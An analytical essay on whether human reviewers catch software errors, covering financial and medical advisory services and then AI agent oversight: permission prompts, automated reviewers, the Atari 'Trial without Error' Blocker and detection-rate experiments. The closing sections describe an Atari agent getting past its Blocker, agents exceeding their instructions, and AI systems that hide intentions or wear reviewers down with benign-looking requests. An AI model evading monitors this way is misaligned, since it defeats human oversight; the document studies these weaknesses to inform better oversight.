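Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested in May that retaining overall accountability is more important than keeping a human in the loop.

There is a good argument for making an executive responsible for the whole service. Suppose software applies an outdated pension rule to 200 clients. Reviewers who catch 40% of errors will correct 80 cases and leave 120 clients with wrong advice. An executive who is responsible for the whole service can have the rule fixed for everyone, and has a reason to test the software before it reaches clients.

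But the executive must first learn that the rule is wrong, and the 80 corrections are one of the most likely ways to find out. This works only if reviewers record what they changed and someone looks for a pattern. The British advisers who intervened in 2018 without leaving a record may have helped their own clients, but their firms could not learn from those interventions. Case-by-case review is therefore more useful to an accountable executive than its detection rate alone suggests.

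Accountability can also exist only on paper. ASIC found that some firms had named someone to answer for each model or business unit but had no senior executive responsible for AI overall. Some needed extra time just to list their uses of AI. While answering ASIC's questions, one firm discovered that its central register was missing some models, which would make them hard for an executive to supervise. Regulators who prefer accountability to case-by-case approval would need to test it as carefully as they would test approval.

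The FCA's latest position is close to the officials'. On 24 November 2026, it published its expectations for "agentic" AI, which can take actions as well as recommend them. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the FCA's reminder that regulatory obligations remain with the firm and its senior managers. In Australia, Mallesons describes a letter from ASIC directing firms to show its advice on AI and cyber security to their boards and risk committees.

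### Who still relies on human approval?

Other regulators still want a person involved in individual cases. In its draft guidance, the ICO expects meaningful human involvement in every decision that a firm does not want treated as solely automated, and Illinois requires a therapist to approve each AI-generated treatment plan. A British lender could satisfy the FCA that a senior manager is accountable for its software and still have to show the ICO that a person considered each refusal.

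Many firms also continue to defend human involvement. Bowie (2026), in *AI assistants for human overseers?*, reports that speakers at a recent Bloomberg event stressed the importance of keeping a human in the loop, but asks how long this will last. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) describes FCA work on cyber security in which firms reported that human oversight "remains critical" even as AI automates more of the task. Cyber security differs from advising savers, and the firms were judging their own arrangements. But the same work points out that when AI finds a weakness, the firm still has to understand the finding and act on it, which applies to advice as well.

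Firms also have a commercial reason to keep people involved. In a survey of more than 5,000 consumers for the Mills Review, the FCA found that 20% would be likely to use AI that acts autonomously within preset goals. Trust and control were among their main concerns. Some of the other 80% may want an expert to check the software, while others may only want to approve its actions themselves. A firm could satisfy either group without knowing how many errors the checks or approvals prevent.

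## What would make the human a working check, and what would it cost?

Firms employ people in hybrid services mainly to keep clients, satisfy licensing rules and have someone who can answer for mistakes. A person can do all of this without catching many errors. Vanguard's advisers who were better at keeping clients earned the firm roughly $800 more in fees on a $500,000 account without changing the portfolio. Garfield got its licence because named solicitors were accountable for the software's work.

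Competition may make human oversight more valuable. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that when firms use the same powerful AI models, competitors can copy a firm's drafts and summaries more easily than its sign-off authority, review process or customers' trust. The firm can then charge for those things, which gives it a reason to invest in good review.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) points out that clients can't easily tell good review from bad, because AI makes the finished work look excellent either way. A firm could signal its quality by promising to pay when its advice is wrong. The promise would cost less for a firm with capable reviewers, because fewer errors would get past them. But a promise that works in a German software contract may be void in a British one and too costly to enforce in an American one.

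### The nearest person takes the blame

Liability can also fall on someone who had little chance of preventing the harm. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in one crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but their instruments misled them.

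In 2018, a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's autonomous mode had disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. The local police chief nevertheless said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charging the safety driver. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives a medical equivalent, in which a chatbot recommends an unsafe medicine and the nurse takes the blame for not catching it.

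Clients still benefit from having a named professional. *Not someone, but something* (2025) describes the comfort of knowing that someone will answer for a decision. The client also has someone to question, complain about or sue, and a professional with a licence to lose may refuse to approve bad advice. But holding the professional responsible is fair only if they can refuse. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) holds that responsible people need both discretion and something to lose, whereas people in a moral crumple zone have something to lose but no discretion.

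Even with discretion, a professional may find it safer to agree with the software. *Explainability matters* (2025) models a practitioner who can either always agree or assess each case independently. Independent assessment catches some errors but also rejects some correct answers. It reduces the practitioner's expected liability only if their ability, *k*, is above

***k* = (1 − *pE*) ÷ [(1 − *p*)*E* + (1 − *pE*)]**

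Here *p* is the chance that the software is right and *E* is how explainable it is, from 0 to 1. If the software is right 90% of the time and fully explainable, the threshold is 0.5. If *E* is 0.5, the threshold rises to about 0.92, so all but the most skilled practitioners do better by agreeing with the software.

The size of the damages does not appear in the formula because doubling them doubles the expected liability from both strategies, so the choice between them stays the same. The model leaves out the time that checking takes. If that time is included, larger damages can encourage checking, but only by practitioners skilled enough to reduce their errors by checking.

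### Two minutes of a physician's time

Doctronic's *Prescription refills without the wait* gives the price of an AI renewal in Utah as $4, but the company's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026), updated in July, says renewals are currently free. If the fee is $4 and a physician costs $120 an hour, or $2 a minute, two minutes of review use up the whole fee.

Little or none of the $4 would be available for review. Doctronic says the fee covers identity checks and retrieving medical records, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). By contrast, the $39 it charges for a video visit would buy 19.5 minutes at the same rate, slightly more than the average visit at the Cedars-Sinai clinic.

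The cost of catching an error depends on how rare errors are:

**cost per error stopped = cost of one review ÷ (error rate × share of errors that the reviewer fixes)**

If the reviewer fixes 40% of errors and each review costs $4, fixing one error costs $250 when 4% of renewals are wrong. It costs $1,000 when 1% are wrong and $10,000 when 0.1% are. As the software improves, the same review becomes harder to justify, unless the remaining errors are very harmful.

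### Judging the case first

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's. The software's answer can't influence that first judgement, and the record shows whether the reviewer later changed their mind.

The German bankers and Recchia's online participants worked this way without becoming more accurate than the software. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the software's answer first, so the method may still have helped somewhat.

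Judging first also lets a service measure its reviewers. In cervical screening, some laboratories have a technologist glance at each slide before the full examination and then compare the two results. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* covers 51,792 cases checked this way. The laboratory as a whole identified 85% to 88% of abnormal cases, but individual technologists ranged from 64% to 100%. A patient whose slide went to the weakest technologist would have had much less protection than average.

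The main drawback is that the reviewer has to work through the case from the beginning, which removes much of the saving from using software. If this takes 20 minutes, it costs $40, or ten times the renewal fee. It may still be worth doing for a small share of cases. *The Institutional Window* argues that working through cases builds people's skill at catching errors, and that the skill fades when they only approve cases.

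### Planting known errors

Airports routinely test their security screeners with software that adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test. This measures performance and, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains, makes targets less rare. That matters because people miss more targets when there are few to find.

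*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in a simpler task. In one experiment, 81 people looked for a T or an O among similar letters, and only a tenth of the 250 ordinary displays contained either. Adding 50 displays with planted targets raised the share of ordinary targets that people found from 68.7% to 74.4%. False alarms stayed below 2%.

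People improved mostly at finding the letter that the researchers planted more often, from 70.5% of targets to 78.9%. For the other letter, the rise from 66.9% to 69.9% could easily be due to chance. If the same is true of advice, planting wrong doses may teach physicians to look for wrong doses without helping them notice a missing diagnosis.

Searching for letters is also much easier to define than judging a patient's history. The best evidence from real work comes from research that Becker and colleagues cite, which found that airports using planted images detected more threats than airports without them, though the airports may have differed in other ways.

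Several simpler remedies have failed to stop people from missing rare targets. Becker and colleagues list studies in which researchers made people wait before answering, showed them half the display at a time, or pointed out areas they had not looked at. Adding a second reader helped in one study but not in another.

Having a physician review 50 planted errors at two minutes each would cost $200. If the physician caught 20, the estimated detection rate would be 40%, with a plausible range of about 28% to 54%. Someone would also have to write realistic errors and make sure that none reached a patient. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) proposes similar tests for people monitoring AI agents, and warns that the results probably overstate everyday detection rates because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

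### Checking the agreements too

Utah's second physician did not review renewals that the first had approved. An audit that includes those renewals can reveal mistakes that both the AI and the first physician made. Auditing 50 cases where the first physician agreed with the AI and 50 where they disagreed, at 20 minutes each, would take about 33 hours and cost $4,000, or 40 cents per renewal across 10,000 renewals.

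Auditing 50 agreements may be too few. Suppose physicians approved 9,100 of 10,000 recommended renewals and the auditors found one error in the 50 they checked. The best estimate would be about 180 errors among the 9,100, but the true number could plausibly be from about five to nearly 1,000. A service with few errors needs a much larger sample, or one that concentrates on riskier drugs.

Audits of a sample are better at measuring errors than stopping them. *Technological advances*, a review of cervical screening in Wales, describes how staff spent 60 seconds rechecking every slide that the first screener had called negative or inadequate. The usual alternative was to recheck 10% of negative slides at normal speed. Even a perfect check of a random tenth finds only about a tenth of the missed cases, so the quick look does better if it catches more than that.

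The quick look can take longer in total than a recheck. At one minute each, 1,000 slides take 1,000 minutes, whereas rechecking 100 slides at five minutes each takes 500. The quick look is also easy to do carelessly. At least two Welsh laboratories slipped known positive slides into the pile to test whether the second look worked.

### Limiting the caseload

Cervical screening also has legal limits on how much one person may review. The American rule quoted by ASCT (2012), a cytology society, sets a maximum of 100 slides in 24 hours and forbids laboratories to use that number as a performance target. Laboratories must set each person's limit based on that person's performance and reassess it every six months. In August, the Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, proposed a maximum of 80 gynaecological slides over a working day of at least eight hours, which would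 allow six minutes per slide.

Automation, by contrast, has led to higher limits. The Food and Drug Administration raised the maximum to 200 slides a day for technologists using one imaging system. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* explains that regulators count a slide as half if the technologist looks only at the areas chosen by the software and sees nothing abnormal. At 200 slides in eight hours, a technologist has an average of 2.4 minutes for each.

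*The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts* cites research on technologists who cut their time per slide from five minutes to 3.7. The share of slides they found abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%, and false negatives rose from 3.8% to 7.0%. Going back to five minutes would take 35% more time and, on these figures, nearly halve the false negatives.

This is the best evidence that a limit on caseload can pay for itself, but it comes from trained people doing a familiar task. Extra time didn't help Recchia's freelancers, probably because they lacked the knowledge to use it well. Breaks may matter as much as daily limits. In a study cited by CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, airport screeners with a high workload began to miss more prohibited items after ten minutes.

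### Written reasons and outside reviewers

Requiring reviewers to write down their reasons makes it harder for them to approve a case without reading it, and gives the firm a record it can search for patterns. This remedy is supported more by common sense than by trials. A minute of writing costs $2, which is half the renewal fee, and reviewers may use stock phrases or have AI write the reasons.

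The rule can also backfire if reviewers must justify only their disagreements, because agreeing then becomes the quickest way to finish a case. A firm could instead choose a random sample of cases and ask reviewers for one sentence on the fact that mattered most, whether they agreed or disagreed. The software could record which documents the reviewer opened and for how long. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) similarly recommends relying on records made at the time instead of an AI agent's later account of its reasoning.

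Reviewers the firm doesn't pay have less reason to approve its work. Cigna's refusal of van Terheyden's blood test stood until an independent reviewer overturned it. But one reversal doesn't show that outsiders are generally more accurate, and they may know less about the software. They also cost more, because they have to learn the firm's systems and get access to confidential files.

An independent auditor is of little use without that access. Pistillo and colleagues describe the most extensive independent assessment so far of automated research at an AI company, in which most of the decisive evidence was redacted. An advice firm could likewise hire an outside auditor and still decide which cases the auditor sees. It would be better for a regulator to choose the auditor and the sample of cases, and charge the firm for the work.

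### Spending the money elsewhere

Even with these remedies, reviewing each case may be a poor use of money. Some writers, like the regulators who prefer accountability to case-by-case approval, would instead hold whoever builds and runs the system responsible. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability away from the person in the loop, because existing law often lets companies that create AI products avoid responsibility for harm. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* favours strict liability, under which a firm pays for harm even if nobody was careless.

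Sometimes the best solution is to stop relying on a human backup. Elish notes that Google refocused its self-driving programme after concluding that it could not reasonably solve the "handoff problem", in which the car drives itself until something unexpected happens and a person must suddenly take over.

Testing the software can prevent more errors than reviewing each renewal for the same money. If 1% of renewals are wrong and reviewers fix 40% of those, spending $4,000 on two-minute reviews of 1,000 renewals stops four errors. The same $4,000 would buy about 33 hours of a physician's time to test the software. If the testing uncovered a fault behind half the errors, it would prevent five errors in these 1,000 renewals and five in every later 1,000.

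But testing can't reveal what a particular patient will leave out, and monitoring outcomes catches some mistakes too late, because an unsuitable pension, for example, may look fine for 20 years.

Compensation gives the firm less reason to improve when fewer patients claim it. Suppose that each of the ten wrong renewals does $1,000 of harm. If every patient claims, the firm pays $10,000, which gives it a strong reason to improve. If only a fifth notice and half of those complain, it pays $1,000, and spending $4,000 on review or testing would cost it more than the claims. Strict liability would therefore work much better if the firm also had to look for errors and tell the people affected.

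Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, take a position between the two. They warn policymakers against carelessly adding a person to a system and set out the many roles a person might play. A regulator can then choose a role and require the conditions that role needs, including time and authority.

### Which cases need a person beforehand?

The choice depends mainly on how much harm an error would do and whether anyone could undo it.

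| Harm from an error | Example | Best use of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Small and easy to undo | A payment reminder for the wrong amount | Test the software, audit a sample and apologise or refund |
| Small but hard to undo | A small debt claim that runs out of time | Fixed rules that block the error, with automatic compensation |
| Large but easy to undo if someone notices | A portfolio that is too risky | Monitor outcomes, audit often and give clients quick access to a person |
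| Large and hard to undo | A blood thinner for a patient with recent bleeding | Fixed rules, plus review beforehand by someone who can question the client |

With two-minute reviews and the same 1% error rate, review pays for itself only if the average error does more than $1,000 of harm, assuming reviewers don't make good advice worse. An error in a payment reminder will rarely do that much harm, but a dangerous prescription easily could.

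A service can also make its mistakes easier to undo. If Doctronic renews a drug for 30 days instead of 90, patients have an earlier chance to mention new symptoms. But they also need three times as many renewals, so some may miss doses.

### What a service could publish

Utah requires Doctronic to report every month. According to Healthesystems, the reports cover renewal requests, the numbers accepted and denied, and the reviewing physician's decisions. Doctronic says it also reports adverse events. These figures help the state follow the pilot, but they don't show how many errors the physicians miss.

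A few others would:

- **Coverage:** the share of cases that a person reviewed before the advice took effect, with the median time spent on each.
- **Detection:** the share of planted errors that reviewers caught and corrected, with the number and type planted and the range between reviewers.
- **Spoiled advice:** the share of correct recommendations that reviewers made worse.
- **Remaining errors:** the share of delivered advice that independent auditors found seriously wrong, in a random sample that includes agreements and cases nobody reviewed.
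- **Repair time:** how long the firm took to correct a serious error and contact the affected clients.

Override rates are cheaper to collect, but cervical screening shows why they are a poor substitute. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* examined the nearest equivalent, the share of slides that each technologist called abnormal. In the first period studied, this share had a correlation of 0.83 with how well technologists detected abnormal cases. In the second period, which had 15 technologists instead of 11, the correlation was 0.28. A regulator who relied on the first result would have misjudged some of the technologists in the second period.

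Publishing a detection rate would also tempt firms to plant errors that are easy to catch. An outside auditor should therefore choose the test errors, preferably from mistakes that reached real clients.

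## Do these services bear out the assumptions of human-in-the-loop safety proposals?

Researchers and companies working on AI safety also rely on people to catch software's mistakes. Their proposals mostly concern systems that act as well as advise, and the errors they are meant to prevent range from a deleted database to a catastrophe. Many people already review software's output in hybrid advisory services, so their experience partly tests what the proposals assume.

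### Blocking the dangerous action

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error, so it normally finds out that an action is disastrous by trying it. To prevent this, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, placed a person between the system and its environment. The person watched each proposed action, replaced any catastrophic one with a safe one, and penalised the system for choosing it. The researchers then trained a second program, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions so that the person could stop watching.

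"Trial without Error" tested human oversight of an AI player in three Atari games. The researchers defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, or dying on the first level of Road Runner. Two of them acted as overseers for about four and a half hours, with the games slowed down. Without oversight, the player caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, and deaths in Road Runner fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

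An early version of the Road Runner Blocker had done much worse. It worked for about 16 million frames, and then deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. The player could score more by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but the player happened to find another, which was to wait in the top right corner for its enemy, the Coyote. The researchers checked the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker and found that the overseers had mislabeled some. Correcting the labels took 20 minutes, and retraining the Blocker on them cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

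Saunders and colleagues had chosen catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment without any skill at the game. Many real disasters begin with a mistake much earlier. The method also needs a lot of human time:

**human time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training**

For Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took about 4.4 hours of human time, at 0.8 seconds per observation and one catastrophe every 166 observations. But once the player had learned to avoid the danger zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take about 110 days of continuous watching. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their version would not scale to more complex environments. As with physicians reviewing prescriptions, catching each error takes more human time as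 the software gets safer.

### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent carries out a task in steps, such as editing files or sending emails, and in the most common arrangement today it stops to ask permission. *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, published in August 2025 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, says that people should keep control over how an agent pursues their goals, "particularly before high-stakes decisions are made". Its April 2026 follow-up, *Trustworthy agents*, describes the user's choice of what Claude can and can't do as the most direct form of control. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* sets a similar rule for the company's coding agent, under which low-risk everyday actions should go ahead smoothly and higher-risk ones should stop for review.

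*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares several of these schemes. OpenAI's Operator agent asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for simple approval or return control to a person, who can change the details. Each agent pauses before a consequential action and continues only after an explicit decision.

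This is sign-off, and it requires more of the person than Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, under which an overseer need not read each output. But the person who signs off is usually the agent's user, who is in much the same position as the plumber who approves Garfield's letters.

### Helping people judge what they can't

Researchers on scalable oversight, including Recchia and colleagues, want AI tools to help people judge work they could not judge alone. One AI system might criticise another's answer, or two might argue opposite sides while a person decides which is right. The researchers hope that judging a well-argued dispute is easier than answering the question unaided, much as following a proof is easier than finding one.

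Recchia and colleagues tested simple versions, with discouraging results. But an AI-written checklist is a weak tool, and people who read arguments for both answers did catch more of the chatbot's errors.

### Six assumptions

These proposals work only if dangerous cases reach a person who can recognise them. That person must also stay attentive, judge independently of the AI, have the authority to stop these cases, and have no financial reason to let them through.

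The Atari experiment met these conditions almost perfectly because it was designed to. The overseers saw every frame, could recognise danger at a glance, and had no reason to approve a bad move, but they still mislabelled some frames. An approval scheme relies on software to pick out the actions worth showing and on the user to understand them. Scalable oversight tries to make the person better at recognising errors, but it depends on the assisting AI not having the same blind spots.

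| Assumption | Effect of the evidence from advisory services | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The dangerous case reaches the person | Weakens it | Utah's renewal software can't escalate a kidney problem that the patient never mentions, and confidence-based deferral misses confident mistakes. |
| The person can recognise it | Mostly weakens it | Reviewers usually caught fewer than half of the known errors, though physicians who spoke to patients noticed things the AI had missed. |
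| The person stays attentive | Barely touches it | No service seems to have published detection rates over a working day. Outside advice, people screening slides missed more when they worked faster. |
| The person judges independently | Weakens it | Freelancers became more confident in the AI's wrong answers after researching them, and many reviewers see only facts that the software collected. |
| The person has authority to stop it | Partly supports it | Utah's physicians could refuse renewals during the first phase, and the German bankers had the last word on their recommendations. |
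| Nobody pays the person to let it through | Weakens it | Doctronic employs the physicians who review its AI, and Vanguard earns more from advisers who keep clients, even if they correct nothing. |

The assumption that reviewers have the authority to reject AI output has the most support, and this condition is also the easiest to meet. A company can quickly add a "reject" button, but giving reviewers the knowledge and time to use it well is harder.

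### One dangerous command

Evidence about people supervising AI agents has begun to fill some of the gaps, especially on attention. Most of it concerns software developers, who adopted agents early.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts; the company's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93%. Like a low override rate, such a high approval rate could mean that people aren't looking or that the agent rarely asks to do anything dangerous. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI, in which 720 of 10,000 actions would have required a person's approval and an automated reviewer rejected seven of those. If the automated reviewer was right, even a perfectly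 attentive person would have approved 99% of the 720.

Anthropic has also measured the detection rate directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it, a far lower rate than in Biro's study, where physicians corrected a third of the flawed drafts.

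Testers blocked about 17% of commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but people who click through prompts quickly also see more of them, so the testers who got past 50 may have been less careful from the start.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace manual approval with the check as the default. Neither point seems enough to explain such a large gap.

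Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that the check allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the tester and the software check to allow a command would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. The testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the check missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to recognise. A human backup is much less useful if it tends to fail in the same cases as the software.

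### Plain language and more frequent trouble

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions. They also blocked about 6% of the actions the task required.

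This task was easier than reviewing code because the prompts described each action in plain language, the whole study took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, while only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

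A second group had help from an AI model that approved eight of the necessary actions itself and sent the other ten actions to the participant. Those ten included all seven out-of-bounds actions, but participants still blocked only 53.9% of these. Better filtering reduced their work but didn't make them more discerning, perhaps because many of their approvals reflected personal preference.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could have forbidden these actions, but in 81% of the rules they told the assistant to ask first. When it asked about an out-of-bounds action, they approved it about two-thirds of the time. This group blocked about 40% of such actions, the lowest share of the three groups. Yan found that participants in all three groups felt highly in control, so that feeling is evidently a poor guide to how much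 a person is stopping.

### Turning the prompts off

Users can also turn off the approval prompts, and dangerous actions can then run without their review. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed.

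Others leave the prompts on but exempt so much that little remains to review. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command beginning with the word "python". Since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, this removes most of the protection.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. The user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do, as when a routine-looking instruction to run a script hid the script's contents. The study covers only reports of trouble, so it can't show how often trouble happens.

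People who switch off the prompts may be acting reasonably. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to supervise the agent while pursuing their own goals. Nobody pays them to approve a dangerous command, but each refusal delays their own work. A reviewer with a daily quota faces a similar temptation. Gaube and colleagues hold that an organisation must deliberately assign people to oversight and train them for it. But someone can become an agent's overseer just by installing it.

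Asking reviewers about more actions may make this worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The reviewer in the second system has much less attention for each action, even though that system looks safer. It is also unclear which five actions to send. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, their agreement was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some apparent failures to recognise danger may therefore be disagreements about what counts as dangerous.

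### How developers check an agent's work

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others. Of the 107 people who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so they probably review requests less carefully than they reported. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges. Habit may therefore reduce attention to routine requests faster than attention to alarming ones.

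Developers oversee agents in other ways too. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, and reviewed the result. They rarely used the form of oversight closest to the Atari experiment, which is watching the agent while it works and stepping in.

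When the developers reviewed the result, they assumed that the agent had followed its plan, accepted code that passed its tests, and skimmed for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. This developer reviewed every line and thought the code looked fine, but admitted they didn't know the language well enough to judge.

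Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much for anyone to read. That is fair, and some shortcuts are better than others. A good test can find a fault that a tired reader would miss. But if the agent misunderstood the task and also wrote the tests, its code may pass them all and still be wrong. Another developer in the study also read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked.

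The developers interviewed were a small and unrepresentative sample. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it less risky to leave the agents unwatched.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has usage data on a much larger scale. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of the agent's work) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests they had moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

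This may be true of some users, but an interruption rate has the same weakness as an override rate. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user could interrupt often for these reasons and still miss a dangerous command. They would also need to act quickly to stop one, because half of all turns end within about 45 seconds.

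### Could safety reviewers do better?

There are good reasons to expect the reviewers in safety proposals to do better than busy developers or physicians. An AI company could train specialists, give them a few serious cases a day and allow an hour for each. It could also give them a complete log of what the agent did, whereas a physician in Utah has no record of what the patient left out. Severe dangers may also be easier to recognise, since a command to wipe a hard drive is more conspicuous than a slightly wrong dose.

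Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API appear irreversible. If software could reliably pick these out, a person would need to review about 80 actions in 10,000, compared with 720 in OpenAI's snapshot. People also seem to think harder about a few larger decisions than about many small ones. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests.

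An agent may also need several dangerous steps to cause a disaster, which gives the reviewer several chances. If a reviewer catches each step 13.6% of the time and the chances are independent, the probability of catching at least one of ten is

**1 − 0.864¹⁰ = 77%**

The real figure would be lower, because someone who approves one step out of habit will probably approve the next. Each step may also look harmless on its own. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, warn that a small mistake can cascade because agents work quickly and across many systems.

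Safety reviewers, however, need to be far more reliable than reviewers in advisory services. An advisory reviewer who stops 40% of errors spares many clients from harm. But suppose that five actions reach a safety reviewer over several years and that any one of them would be catastrophic. A reviewer who catches 40% of such actions has only a 1% chance of stopping all five (0.4⁵), while one who catches 95% has a 77% chance (0.95⁵).

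Showing that a reviewer was this good would also take a lot of testing. By the rule of thumb used for the Utah pilots, a reviewer would have to catch 60 planted dangers in a row to make a miss rate above 5% implausible, and 300 in a row for 1%. Even then, the result would cover only the kinds of danger the testers thought to plant.

People can also correct an advisory service's mistakes after it gives advice, which may not be possible when a mistake causes a catastrophe. A pharmacist can question a renewal, a client can complain, and an auditor can find a faulty rule before it affects more people.

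The biggest difference may be that some safety proposals are meant to protect against AI systems that hide what they are doing, or against outsiders who manipulate them. Software that miscalculates the deadline for a plumber's claim doesn't hide the error from the solicitor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work by Google DeepMind on attacks that could wear reviewers down with repeated requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. Trębacz and colleagues caution that a model hiding its intentions could send their automated reviewer a request that looks benign. It could presumably send the same request to a human.

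The evidence from advisory services doesn't show whether people can catch deliberately misleading advice, because none of the wrong advice in it was wrong on purpose. But people who overlook accidental errors are unlikely to do better against an opponent trying to mislead them. Even without trying to deceive its Blocker, the Road Runner player got past it by random exploration.

Anthropic still warns that its automated check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. In its own test, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. The warning is reasonable if "careful" review means review by a specialist who has enough time and understands the system well. Anthropic's experiment with the 1,053 testers did not measure how many dangerous commands such a specialist would catch.
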